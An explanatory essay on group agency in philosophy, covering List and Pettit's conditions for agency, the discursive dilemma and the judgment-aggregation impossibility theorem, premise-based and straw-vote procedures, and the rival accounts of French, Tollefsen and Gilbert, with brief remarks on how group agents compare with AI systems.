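# Group agency: whether corporations and research collectives are agents

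## What it means to call a group an agent

Group agency is the capacity of an organised body of people, such as a company, a court, a university or a state, to hold beliefs and goals of its own and to act on them. Philosophers disagree about whether any group has this capacity. Those who doubt it think that talk of what a company wants is shorthand for what its managers and shareholders want.

The disagreement has a practical side. Suppose a research institute wants the results that a very capable artificial intelligence could produce, but does not want to build a machine with aims of its own. It uses software only to propose hypotheses, designs and code on request, and people choose which proposals to keep. None of the tools has a goal, and no person does the research alone. The institute may have avoided creating a self-directed agent, or the tools, the people and the rules connecting them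 may together be one. Deciding which is true requires a definition of an agent that does not assume a human being or a machine.

### Three conditions

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives such a definition. An agent is a system, within some environment, that meets three conditions:

- It has representations, or "beliefs", which encode how things are.
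- It has goals, or "desires", which encode how things should be.
- It can act on its environment in pursuit of the goals and in line with the representations.

List's everyday example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to the kitchen. But the definition requires less than the words "belief" and "desire" usually imply. Any state that depicts the agent's surroundings counts as a representation, and any state that determines what the agent tries to bring about counts as a goal. In a company, a representation might be a sales forecast that the board has adopted and the departments work from, and a goal might be a target in the annual plan. Because the definition concerns only what these states do, List can say that agency runs on biological hardware in animals, electronic hardware in robots and social hardware in groups.

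Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* (2011) with List, likes to start explaining agency with a robot. The robot in *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) has the single goal of setting objects upright on a table top. Its sensors scan the table for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side. When they detect one, the robot's internal state changes, and the changed state steers the wheels, grips and levers until the object stands. Odd lighting may cause the robot to misrepresent where a bottle is, or it may knock a glass at the table's edge onto the floor. Pettit still counts it as an agent, provided that it forms its representations and pursues its goal reliably under normal conditions.

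Pettit doesn't count a sunflower as an agent, although it reliably turns to face the sun, which looks like pursuing a goal. He holds that an agent must keep pursuing its goal through larger changes in circumstances than the angle of the sun. The robot copes with bottles of different sizes and shapes, at different distances and in different directions, acting differently in each case to achieve the same result. Agency is therefore partly a matter of degree, with no sharp lower limit. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, grants that even a thermostat might be an agent in a very basic sense, but adds that there is little point in calling it one because a mechanical explanation is simpler.

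Cases where behaviour is highly flexible but directed from outside are more troublesome. A puppet may dodge a stick, hunt for a lost hat and try a second door when the first will not open. Each adjustment depends on the puppeteer, who sees the stick and wants the hat found, while nothing in the puppet represents the stick or the goal of finding the hat.

A look-up table is harder to dismiss than a puppet, because nobody controls it while it runs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. The number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite, so a large team could in principle record every one in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine takes the first sentence it receives, finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After each new message,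 it searches again for recordings that match the whole conversation so far. Its replies will make sense whatever anyone types, but Block holds that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers did all the thinking. He compares it with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies without having thought of them. The person at the other end of the radio has to hear the question and respond during the conversation, as a puppeteer has to act during the performance, whereas the programmers finished their work before the conversation began.

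Block was writing about intelligence, and nobody could build his machine, but the example also bears on agency. The table would respond suitably whatever people typed, so flexible behaviour is not quite enough for agency. The behaviour must also come from representations and goals that belong to the system. A system can meet this requirement even if people designed it. Block argues similarly that if engineers give a machine general means of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if skilful parents produced it. A defender of group agency can say the same of a company whose founders wrote its procedures but did not foresee most of the cases those procedures now settle. A company that only looked up its founder's instruction for each case would be closer to the table.

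### Three ways in which actions combine

Groups can do a great deal without being agents. Pettit distinguishes aggregate, shared and corporate agency, which people conflate in ordinary speech.

In aggregate agency, many people act separately and their actions have one combined effect. For example, thousands of buyers and sellers, each acting for private reasons, produce the price of wheat, though none of them need have intended it. An economist can explain the price without supposing that the traders as a group had a goal. List similarly says that ascribing beliefs and goals to the whole collection of pedestrians who happen to be on a street at one moment would not help explain what the collection does.

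Shared agency is one action that several people carry out together. Pettit describes bathers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, nobody is able or willing to do it alone, and the obvious plan is to form a human chain. Each can see that enough others will join in. They form the chain and rescue the child as a group, but the intentions behind the rescue are those of the individual bathers.

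Pettit shows what the bathers lack by changing the story and asking how the group would then have acted. Suppose a life raft had been lying nearby, or the same people had been out on a hike and had come across the child on a crumbling cliff edge. The group's organisation doesn't settle the answer, because it has none beyond this one rescue. One could only guess what plan these particular helpful people would have come up with.

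With a company the same sort of question does have an answer, if a rough one. A company has what Pettit calls a "plan for making plans": standing procedures for working out which purposes to advance, in what order and by what means. If a supplier fails or a law changes, there is a fact about how the company would revise its view of the situation and what it would then do, at least within the range of situations that its procedures cover. The fact also outlasts changes of staff. This is corporate agency, one agent made of many people, and it is what "group agent" means from here on. (Churches, trade unions, clubs and states are on Pettit's list alongside commercial firms.)

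The kinds can occur together. A board that meets and passes a resolution performs a shared action, and the resolution may be part of how the company functions as an agent. But List holds that joint action is not sufficient for group agency and, logically, not even necessary. He classes striking workers, like the bathers, as individuals cooperating. The union that called the strike is different because it has officers, rules and aims that persist after the strike ends. A group's members may fight for years over its direction, and the group can still be an agent as long as its overall behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of goals. The institute with its tools and choosers could in principle be any of the three kinds.

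### Supervenience and the intentional stance

Those who believe in group agents say that a group's attitudes *supervene* on its members and their organisation, meaning that the group's beliefs and goals cannot differ unless something about the members, or how they are organised, differs too. List argues that this dependence does not prove the sceptic right, because the group's view on a question may depend on what members think about many other questions, so nobody can infer it from their opinions on that question alone. The argument usually starts from the discursive dilemma, in which voters who are each consistent produce an inconsistent group. Supervenience is different from causation. Engineers cause a computer program to be as it is, but its states are not made up of theirs, whereas a group's attitudes are made up of what its members think and do.

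The *intentional stance* is Daniel Dennett's name for predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. The method works for people and complex animals, but it is no use for a volcano, which physical laws predict better. Dennett holds that being an agent consists entirely in being predictable in this way, so anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an agent. List treats successful prediction only as good evidence that the system meets the three conditions. The two views therefore differ on Block's table. An observer could predict its replies very well by supposing that it had opinions and wanted to express them, so Dennett's criterion, read literally, makes the table an agent. On List's view, the observer has strong but misleading evidence, and looking inside the machine would correct the mistake.

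### Agency, consciousness and moral standing

None of the three conditions is about experience. List separates two things that people mean by consciousness. One is awareness, which means holding information explicitly and being able to access and report it. It is not hard to see how a group agent could have this, and people commonly ask what the FBI was aware of during an investigation. The other is phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of seeing red or being in pain. Deborah Tollefsen, another defender of group agency, says that agency does not require it. Many people seem to share this intuition. In a study that List cites, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found participants much less willing to attribute conscious feelings to groups than intentions, though later work by Bryce Huebner and colleagues suggests that this reluctance varies with culture.

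Whether any group is phenomenally conscious is disputed, though groups could be agents either way. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, because any material criterion broad enough to include both small mammals and intelligent aliens would also include the United States. List argues the opposite using integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much the parts of a system depend on one another. The theory's measure of this dependence is low if the system can be divided into two parts that run largely independently. Companies and states divide easily into departments that depend more on their own staff than on the rest, and much of their information processing happens inside individual heads. Their score should therefore be low, lower than that of a mouse's brain. List calls the theory controversial and his conclusion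 conditional on it, and he allows that a science-fiction group might score higher.

Whether a group has moral standing, meaning interests that count for their own sake, is a separate question from whether it is responsible for what it does. List and Pettit would hold an oil company responsible for its spills but grant it only those rights that serve individual people, such as the right to make contracts. Critics asked how they could justify treating the company and a person differently when both meet the same definition of agency. List concedes that the definition alone offers no obvious answer, and he proposes that the difference is consciousness, because an agent that feels nothing can matter only derivatively. Others dispute even group responsibility. Baddorf (2016), in *Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility*, argues that any moral responsibility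 a complex group has reduces to that of its members.

Registering a company as a legal person does not settle whether it is an agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, distinguishes legal personhood, a formal status that lets its holder bear rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn has legal personhood but cannot yet sign a contract. A shell company that exists only on paper is also a legal person, though it may have no representations or goals.

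### The main positions

List and Pettit are realists who hold that suitably organised groups meet the three conditions and are agents over and above their members. Peter French locates a corporation's agency in its internal decision structure, the chart of offices and the rules that turn individual acts into a corporate decision. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who make a joint commitment become a plural subject distinct from each of them. For Tollefsen, a group is an agent if others can successfully interpret it as one. Some writers go further and describe corporations as superintelligences that already exist. Michael Bratman explains shared agency through the interlocking plans of individuals, without a group mind. Manuel Velasquez argues that actions always originate in a corporation's members and that the corporation itself has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Fourie ranks this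 as the strongest sustained objection.

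## The case for real group agents: List and Pettit

The best-developed case for realism about group agents starts from a problem about voting. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) consider a group that needs a view on several connected questions. Even if each member's answers are consistent, a group that adopts the majority's answer to each question may end up contradicting itself. Groups have ways of avoiding the contradiction, but these can leave a group with judgments that few or none of its members share. The argument for group agents depends heavily on this difference between the group's judgments and its members'.

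### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In one of their examples, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if and only if a valid contract was in place (p) and the defendant's behaviour breached it (q). A judge should therefore vote for liability only if he or she accepts both.

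| | p: valid contract? | q: breach? | p and q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no |
| Judge B | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge reasons correctly. A and B form the majority that finds a contract, B and C form the majority that finds a breach, and only B is in both. If the court adopts every majority view, it will hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable, which is an inconsistent set of views that none of the judges holds.

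Kornhauser and Sager asked whether such a court should vote on the verdict, in which case the defendant goes free, or on the two grounds for it, in which case the defendant loses. List and Pettit argue more generally that a group can either follow the majority of its members on each question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule a majority. They call this choice the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group of three or more people who try to reason together, whether or not the law specifies the relevant grounds.

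Pettit (2003) gives a more extreme example in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. The employees of a company they own are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. In a group of three, one worker doubts that the danger is serious, another doubts that the guard would work and the third doubts that the loss is bearable. Each condition therefore gets two votes out of three, although all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

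Pettit argues that groups outside the courts can also run into this problem, even if their members vote the same way for different reasons and never agree on a list of grounds, because they still build up a record of decisions. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to increase other spending as well, and it must find the money for whatever it promises. One member would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to pay for more of everything else, and the third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's budget adds up. But there is a majority against higher taxes, a majority for more defence spending and a majority for more other spending, so a party that follows the majority each time will promise to increase both kinds of spending without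 the taxes to fund them.

### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is one aggregation procedure, meaning a rule that turns members' judgments into the group's judgments, and a group might hope to do better with another. List and Pettit proved that no procedure whatever satisfies the following four conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for every combination of judgments that the members might hold, provided that each member's own judgments are rational.
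- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. That is, the group accepts either each proposition on its agenda or the negation, never accepts both, and accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from others it accepts.
- **Anonymity.** It matters how many members hold an opinion, and it doesn't matter which members they are.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on what the members think about that same proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

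The theorem applies to any group of two or more people whose agenda includes p, q, "p and q", and the negations of these. The proof is short. Under anonymity, only the number of supporters counts, and under systematicity, a given number has the same effect for every proposition. So if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. The proof then needs only a set of opinions for which this rule leads to a contradiction.

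In a group with an even number of members, half can accept p while the other half accept "not p". The two propositions then have equal support, so the group either accepts both, which is inconsistent, or accepts neither, which leaves its judgments incomplete.

That might suggest that the whole difficulty is about ties, but an odd number of members does not help. Take a group of n people, where n is odd and at least three, and let their opinions be as follows:

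| Number of members | p | q | not both p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (n − 1)/2 | accept | accept | reject |
| 1 | accept | reject | accept |
| 1 | reject | accept | accept |
| (n − 3)/2 | reject | reject | accept |

Propositions p and q each have (n − 1)/2 + 1 = (n + 1)/2 supporters, and "not both" has 1 + 1 + (n − 3)/2, which is also (n + 1)/2. The group must therefore accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them, deductive closure requires it to accept "p and q" as well, which contradicts "not both". If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", because it has rejected "not both". But p follows from "p and q", and the group has rejected p. Collective rationality fails in both cases, which completes the proof. When n is three, the opinions in this table are those of the contract judges.

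Besides majority voting, the proof rules out a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and even a rule by which the smaller side wins, as long as the group applies the same rule to everything. Allowing for the fact that real people are often inconsistent doesn't avoid this result. List and Pettit assume perfectly rational members, and a procedure that fails for them also fails for a wider range of members that includes them.

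The theorem's relevance to real groups depends largely on systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is a demanding condition. It requires the court to treat "not both" exactly as it treats p. Suppose the court instead accepted p, q or liability only when all the judges did, and accepted the negation otherwise. It would then find no contract, no breach and no liability. This rule is complete, consistent, deductively closed and anonymous on the court's agenda, although it gives every judge a veto. But it becomes inconsistent if the court must also say whether p and q have the same answer. Only B thinks they do, so the court would deny it despite having answered no to both.

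How the questions are connected therefore matters as much as the number of voters. Later theorists replaced systematicity with a weaker requirement: the group's judgment on each proposition must depend only on members' judgments on that proposition, but not necessarily in the same way for every proposition. They also tried replacing anonymity with the requirement that no member be a dictator. In *Propositionwise judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2009) identify the agendas for which a procedure of this weaker kind can still treat members equally or deny each of them a veto. Such a procedure may be available to a group with a short, simple agenda but not to one with a richer agenda.

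### How groups get around the theorem

Courts, companies and parties form usable views, so they must be breaking at least one of the conditions. The mildest way is to give up universal domain and rely on members not to disagree in the patterns that lead to inconsistency. Majority voting avoids inconsistency if the members can be lined up from left to right so that, on each proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. In a group with an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the group's judgments are the same as that person's and are consistent because that person's are. No ordering of A, B and C has this property. Discussion may bring a group closer to having such an ordering, but no group can count on that.

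Another way is to require more than a simple majority. Suppose the agenda has k propositions, counting a proposition and its negation as one, and the group accepts a proposition only if more than (k − 1)/k of its members do. Fewer than 1/k of the members then dissent from any accepted proposition. Even if different people dissent each time, the dissenters together make up less than the whole group. At least one member therefore agrees with everything the group accepts, and since that member is consistent, so is the group.

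Under this rule, a group's judgments can be incomplete. The contract court is considering three propositions, so it would need more than two-thirds of its judges, meaning all three, to accept any of them. The judges aren't unanimous on any proposition, so the court would have no view on the contract, the breach or the liability. A threshold of exactly two-thirds would still allow inconsistency, because p, q and "not both" each have two votes out of three. With ten propositions, the threshold rises to over 90 per cent. List and Pettit think that most groups working under such a rule would be in "a state of suspended animation".

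A group can also give up anonymity and adopt all of one member's judgments. This works perfectly, but it doesn't support realism about group agents, because there is no reason to count a second mind if the group thinks only what one person thinks. More often, someone has limited power to step in when the group's judgments clash. List and Pettit see something like this in companies, where the directors have implicit authority to keep the company's position coherent and the shareholders can revolt if the directors do this badly.

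Realists get most from the ways out that give up systematicity. The simplest is the premise-based procedure:

1. The group picks out certain propositions as premises. They must be logically independent, so that any combination of answers to them is possible.
2. The members take a majority vote on each premise.
3. The group accepts whatever follows from the results, and nobody votes on the conclusion.

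The contract court would find that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it. It would therefore hold the defendant liable, though two of its three judges disagree with that verdict. The workers would accept that the danger is serious, that the guard would be effective and that the loss is bearable, so they would give up their pay rise, though none of them thinks they should.

Systematicity rules this out when the group uses majority voting for the premises, because it requires majority voting for the conclusion too. If the group instead derives the conclusion from its votes on the premises, it no longer matters how many people accept the conclusion itself. With two premises and an odd number of voters, at least one person must accept the conclusion, since any two majorities have a member in common. Three majorities need not all share a member, so the workers' group can accept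 a conclusion that none of the workers accepts.

The procedure works only if people can agree on what the premises are. Legal doctrine settles this for a court. Elsewhere, as List and Pettit point out, one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion. A worker who is sure that the sacrifice is wrong could reasonably infer that one of the three conditions is false. The group could follow that worker and overrule a majority on one of the conditions rather than on the conclusion, and its judgments would be just as consistent.

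### The straw-vote procedure

For groups that reach their decisions over months or years, the obvious premises are past commitments. The party that has ruled out higher taxes and promised more defence spending would conclude in September that it must cut other spending, whatever most members want. But the result depends on the order in which the questions came up. If the party had voted on taxes and other spending first, it would have had to cut defence. If it had started with defence and other spending, it would have had to raise taxes. The same three people with the same opinions could thus produce any of three programmes.

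A party could in theory leave its contradictory promises in place, but Pettit argues that groups with a purpose generally can't function this way. To pursue its purpose, a group has to judge what opportunities it has and which means are best. If those judgments conflict, the actions based on them can't all serve the purpose, and the group loses its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders. It also can't resolve every conflict by abandoning what it said before, because nobody would take it seriously. Pettit concludes that such groups will have to "collectivize reason", meaning they must make the group's own judgments consistent instead of leaving each member to be consistent separately. Unlike the theorem, this is a claim about how groups behave under pressure, and it could turn out to be false of many of them. Some parties have won elections while making incompatible promises. Pettit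 allows for occasional inconsistency, open or hidden, and says only that a group couldn't make a habit of it and remain effective.

Pettit's straw-vote procedure is a way of collectivising reason without being tied for ever to early decisions:

1. When a new question comes up, the members take a provisional majority vote on it.
2. They check the result against the judgments that the group has already adopted.
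3. If there is no conflict, the group adopts the result. If there is a conflict, the members identify the judgments that cannot all stand together.
4. They discuss which of these to give up, and vote on it. They may choose the new judgment or an old one.
5. They vote again on the judgment they have chosen, this time with a view to reversing it. If the vote fails, they go back and look for another way of removing the conflict.
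6. When the remaining judgments are consistent, the group adopts them, and the members act on them even if they voted the other way.

In the party's case, the provisional vote in September goes two to one for more spending, and someone points out that the money isn't there. The party now has three judgments that cannot all stand. Each of its three members opposed a different one, so if they all keep voting on their own opinions, each will want to drop a different judgment and no proposal will get a majority. To break the deadlock, at least one member has to vote to give up something he or she believes in so that the party has a position it can defend. That member is working out what the party should think, given what else it thinks, rather than just reporting his or her own opinion about tax or defence.

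The procedure also differs from a premise-based vote in that its result depends on how the discussion goes and which judgment the members agree to give up, so nobody can calculate it from their initial opinions. Like the premise-based procedure, it may tempt members to vote insincerely when they can see where an honest vote will lead. Individualists have stressed this difficulty.

### Why the group's view still depends on its members

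List and Pettit (2006), in *Group agency and supervenience*, hold that a group's judgments supervene on those of its members, even if the group can accept what all its members reject. They call this relation "set-wise", not "proposition-wise", because the group's judgment on one proposition depends on the members' judgments on many. The relation is also commonly called holistic.

Two versions of the contract court illustrate the difference. In the original, the judges would vote no, yes and no on liability, and the premise-based procedure makes the defendant liable. In the second version, only judge C's views change: C now accepts that there was a contract but denies that there was a breach. C still thinks the defendant is not liable, so the three opinions on liability are the same. But a majority no longer accepts that there was a breach, so the court finds the defendant not liable. The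 judges' opinions on liability therefore don't determine the court's verdict, but their opinions on the contract and the breach do, together with the court's procedure.

The group's judgment depends partly on its procedure. If the original three judges voted directly on liability, they would reach the opposite verdict from the one they would reach by voting on the premises, even though no judge's beliefs had changed. This is compatible with supervenience, which allows for differences in organisation as well as in members. But it rules out the simple kind of reduction on which "the court holds that the defendant is liable" just means that most of the judges do.

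The philosopher Anthony Quinton had defended a reduction of that kind. He thought that saying the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are, and he took the same view of every group. Pettit uses the workers' vote on the pay rise against him. If the company judges that the sacrifice is worth making, and speaks and acts accordingly, then describing its judgment cannot be shorthand for describing what most workers think, since they all think the opposite.

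The contract court is weaker evidence than the workers' company. On the premise-based procedure, the court agrees with judge B about everything, so a sceptic could say that it has merely adopted B's opinions. None of the workers agrees with their company about everything. The company accepts all three conditions and the sacrifice, while each worker rejects one of the conditions and the sacrifice. But a sceptic can still give a longer reduction of the company's judgments to the workers' judgments about all the conditions, together with the rule for combining them. List and Pettit's own account of supervenience implies that some such reduction is always available. The theorem counts against matching the group's judgments with its members' one by one, but it does not settle whether the longer reduction makes the group's mind superfluous.

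### From consistent judgments to an agent

A group needs more than consistent judgments to be an agent. Suppose a statistician collects answers from three strangers and runs them through the premise-based procedure. The output could be a consistent set of judgments that none of the strangers holds, but nobody would think the strangers had become an agent. They have no common goal, and nobody will act on the result or revise it later. The theorem concerns only judgments, not goals or actions, and it doesn't imply that any actual group is rational.

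Pettit tries to supply what is missing by saying what it takes to be an intentional subject, his term here for something with beliefs and intentions of its own. An intentional subject must have what he calls rational unity. If it believes p and learns that p implies q, it must come to believe q or give up one of its other beliefs. If it wants something, believes an action will bring it about and has no reason against the action, it must tend to act. Like people, it need only meet these requirements within reasonable limits and when conditions are favourable.

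This requirement is also why he thinks shared intentions are not enough. On Michael Bratman's account, two people share an intention to do something when each intends that they do it, partly because the other does, and all this is common knowledge between them. A group that had agreed to treat every majority vote as its view could meet these conditions and still contradict itself from one month to the next. But when a group collectivises reason around a common purpose, one can rely on it either to respond to something new as its past judgments and intentions require or to revise those judgments and intentions. The discontinuity also extends from judgment to action, because the company that judges in favour of the pay sacrifice will go on to make it.

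A group of this kind functions like an agent, but functioning like one may not be the same as being one. Pettit considers several reasons that someone might give for separating the two:

- *A mind needs special material.* He answers that there seems to be nothing inherently mental about brain tissue either.
- *An agent must work from the inside, and not by remote control or advance rigging.* This is what disqualifies the puppet and Block's look-up table, but Pettit thinks that a group forms its judgments through its own internal organisation.
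- *An agent's states must have definite contents, which come only from evolution or training.* He answers that a group's judgments get their contents from the words in which its members state them.
- *Counting the group as well as its members is counting the same thing twice.* He agrees that the group could not exist without members, but holds that it counts separately because it forms attitudes that can differ so sharply from theirs.

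The reply about remote control is a little hasty. It fits the party, whose members work out their position as they go along. It fits a group less well if one person decides what the premises are, when to vote and how to put the question, because much of the organisation would then be in that person's head. One would have to look at a particular group to find out whether it passes.

Pettit acknowledges that a group agent would have no senses or memory of its own, though it could adopt what its members have seen or remember. It would make all-or-nothing judgments rather than hold beliefs to different degrees. Those judgments would usually concern the narrow range of matters relevant to its purpose, so a trade union might have a firm position on overtime but none on the age of the universe.

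### The indispensability argument

Pettit's reasoning goes from how a group is organised to the conclusion that it is an agent. List has an argument that starts from the other end, with what social scientists need in order to explain what groups do. It has two premises:

1. One can't make sense of the behaviour of certain organised groups without ascribing agency to them.
2. If one has to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, that provisionally justifies believing that it really has the property.

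It follows that there is a provisional justification for believing that those groups really are agents.

List supports the first premise with examples from economics and international relations. Economists model a firm as a rational actor that maximises profit, and he suggests that a firm may fit the model of a self-interested maximiser better than any human being does. Scholars of the Cold War treat the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game, each choosing its moves based on what it expects the other to do. The second premise applies a general view about science, that the best guide to what exists in an area is the best theory of it. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetic fields because they can't explain certain phenomena without them. The justification is provisional because a better theory might come along, or there might be some special reason to distrust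 the present one.

The theorem gives the first premise some support. Anyone who predicted whether the workers' company would buy the guard by asking the workers whether it should would get the wrong answer. But this doesn't show that an account of the company is "indispensable", because a longer account of the workers' opinions on all three conditions would give the right answer. To defend the premise, a realist has to explain why we still need the account of the company when the longer one is available.

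List (2025) writes about people and machines in *Can AI systems have free will?*, but his argument could also be used in a reply here. He says that a mental state is the *difference-making cause* of an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. Suppose someone raises an arm to vote yes in a committee. The intention to vote yes meets both conditions, but the exact state of the person's neurons does not, because the arm would still have gone up if the details had been different. We should therefore explain the action by the intention, even though the neurons carried it out.

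This reasoning applies fairly well to groups. Suppose the company buys the guard. It would still have done so if two of the workers had swapped opinions, or if all three had accepted every condition. So the exact pattern of votes is too detailed to be the difference-maker, and the company's judgment that the sacrifice was worth making looks like a better candidate. A sceptic can answer that "most workers accepted each condition" also covers all these variations, and mentions only workers. That seems a fair answer for a simple premise-based vote. It is harder to give for a group that uses straw votes over many years, since there may be no short description of its members' opinions that covers all the ways it could have reached the same view. The case for indispensability may therefore be stronger for old and complicated organisations than for the three-person groups in the examples.

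An interpretivist like Dennett doesn't need the second premise, since on that view a group that is best explained as an agent is one. List needs it because he treats successful explanation only as evidence of agency. In the 2025 paper, he compares this evidence to a driving licence. A licence is a good sign that someone can drive, but it isn't what the ability consists in, and a person can have either without the other. Similarly, an observer might wrongly take an organisation for an agent, or fail to recognise that it is one.

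List's distinction between levels of description helps answer the objection that a company is really just people sending messages and following rules, and that talk of its beliefs is at best a convenient fiction. He uses it to answer the same objection about computers. At one level a computer is a device with electricity flowing through microchips, and at another it is running a piece of software. The electrical description is correct, but that doesn't make the software description incorrect, and no software engineer could do without it. A human being is likewise both a system of cells and someone who keeps promises. If having a lower-level description were enough to show that something was not an agent, there would be no human agents either. So the fact that a group consists only of people following rules does not show that it isn't an agent, though this leaves open which groups need the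 higher-level description.

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, running on social rather than electronic hardware. He borrows from Rohit Parikh the term *social software*, which covers voting systems, institutions and other procedures that we can think of as computations carried out by people. The premise-based procedure is a very short program in this sense, and the judges both provide its inputs and execute its steps. Group agents and AI systems both have to combine information from different sources, keep their representations consistent overall and update them as their surroundings change. An important difference is that a group's members have their own opinions about what the output should be. List also expects new technology to blur the boundaries between biological, electronic and social hardware. An institute whose staff vote on hypotheses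 proposed by software would already be running on a mixture of them.

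## Other grounds for counting groups as agents

List and Pettit base much of their case for group agency on what a group must do to keep its judgments consistent. Other philosophers count groups as agents for different reasons, and they disagree about which groups qualify. Suppose a manufacturing company has five directors and three thousand employees. The directors resolve to close a plant, and the managers then dismiss the staff and sell the machines. Four accounts give different grounds for saying that the company itself decided to close the plant. On one account, whether the company decided this depends on how the directors reached their decision.

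### French's internal decision structure

Peter French argued in 1979 that a corporation's internal decision structure makes it an agent. As Fourie explains, the structure allows people to redescribe what individuals do as something the corporation intends. For example, when five directors raise their hands at a properly called meeting, and the company's rules let the board dispose of its property, their act is also the company's decision to close a plant. If they raised their hands over dinner, the company would not have decided anything. The company's reason can also differ from the directors' reasons. One director may have voted for closure to please the chairman, while the company closed the plant because its policy is to shut any plant that loses money three years running.

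French contrasts corporations with loose collections of people such as crowds. Critics answer that this is a difference of degree, and that deciding which bodies have enough structure requires a further practical judgment.

A more damaging complaint is that organisation charts often don't show how companies really decide things. Perhaps the chief executive and the largest shareholder settled the closure privately in January, and the board meeting was a formality. A defender of French can reply that the structure consists of the rules people in the company actually follow, written or not. If nobody would have dismissed staff on the basis of the January conversation, the company had not yet decided. This seems right, but it means one can't identify a group agent from its paperwork. The structure also doesn't ensure that a company's decisions are consistent with one another, as List and Pettit's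 procedures are meant to do.

### Tollefsen's interpretivism

Tollefsen, in *Groups as Agents*, starts from how people ordinarily make sense of one another. An employee might say that the company thinks the plant can't make money and wants to cut costs. The employee can then predict that the company will turn down new orders for the plant and ignore any petition that doesn't come with a subsidy. On Tollefsen's view, as on Dennett's, the company really has those beliefs and desires if such predictions keep coming true. People can often make these predictions without considering individual managers. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, cites Tollefsen's example of predicting how the Ford Motor Company will respond to a rise in petrol prices.

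She means this literally. Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, had already argued that certain groups are literally intentional agents and criticised attempts to analyse their attitudes as those of individual members.

Critics often complain that interpretivism counts too many things as agents. It might count the market, for example, because commentators say that the market wants a cut in interest rates and sometimes predict prices correctly on that basis. But *Groups as Agents* holds that an interpreter assumes the agent has a rational point of view, from which it can assess whether its attitudes are consistent and true. A company can do this, for example when its auditors find that the sales forecast for the plant contradicts the published accounts. Traders also remove inconsistent prices by buying in one place and selling in another, but they do so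 for private profit, not to correct the market's opinion on its behalf.

Strohmaier has a different objection, based on distinct groups that always have the same members. For example, the five partners of a firm with no staff might also be the only members of a conservation society. They meet as the society and resolve to turn an old factory site back into a wetland. The next week all five start clearing the site, which a firm that wanted to sell the land would also do. The members know which group made the decision because they were at the meeting, but an interpreter who considers only how the five deal with the outside world can't tell whether it was the society or the firm.

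Strohmaier therefore prefers functionalism, the view that a group has a belief if one of its internal states plays the causal role of a belief. An interpretivist could count the minutes of the meeting as behaviour, but Strohmaier points out that counting everything that happens inside the group would leave little difference between the two theories. An interpretivist could also reply that there is no fact about which group is clearing the site, but this is hard to accept when any of the five could say which group it is. The objection may also apply to List and Pettit's 2011 book, which Strohmaier reads as interpretivist.

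### Gilbert's joint commitment

Margaret Gilbert's standard example, which goes back to *Walking Together* (1990), is two people on a walk. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) they are Marta and José, walking to the bank. If José stops halfway, Marta can demand that he carry on and rebuke him in a way that a bystander can't. If he wants to go home, he should get her agreement, not just announce that he's going. Neither of them has to personally want to reach the bank. It is still their collective goal even if Marta plans to start a quarrel on the way and José plans to complain about his knee.

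Gilbert explains all this in terms of joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means that they are to act and speak together as a single person with that goal would. In the basic case, they become committed when each openly expresses readiness for the commitment and both know this. Neither can then cancel it alone, and each owes it to the other to conform. This obligation isn't a moral one, since two burglars who are jointly committed to a burglary owe it to each other to turn up even though it would be morally wrong to do so. Gilbert calls people who are jointly committed in some way a plural subject, and takes "We want to win" to be about them together rather than short for "Each of us wants to win".

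Gilbert also allows people to accept in advance that a particular person or process will commit them, within limits. The company's three thousand employees never met to express their readiness to close a plant, but if they joined on the understanding that the board decides such matters, its resolution commits them all. The plant's manager may think the closure foolish and still owe it to the others to carry it out. *Joint Commitment* extends the account to conventions and to political institutions that large populations support over long periods.

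Someone who took the job out of desperation may not have expressed the readiness Gilbert requires, though Gilbert could answer that signing the contract expresses readiness, whatever the motive. Pettit asks only that members knowingly go along with what the group requires, even if they do so unwillingly because the alternative is starvation.

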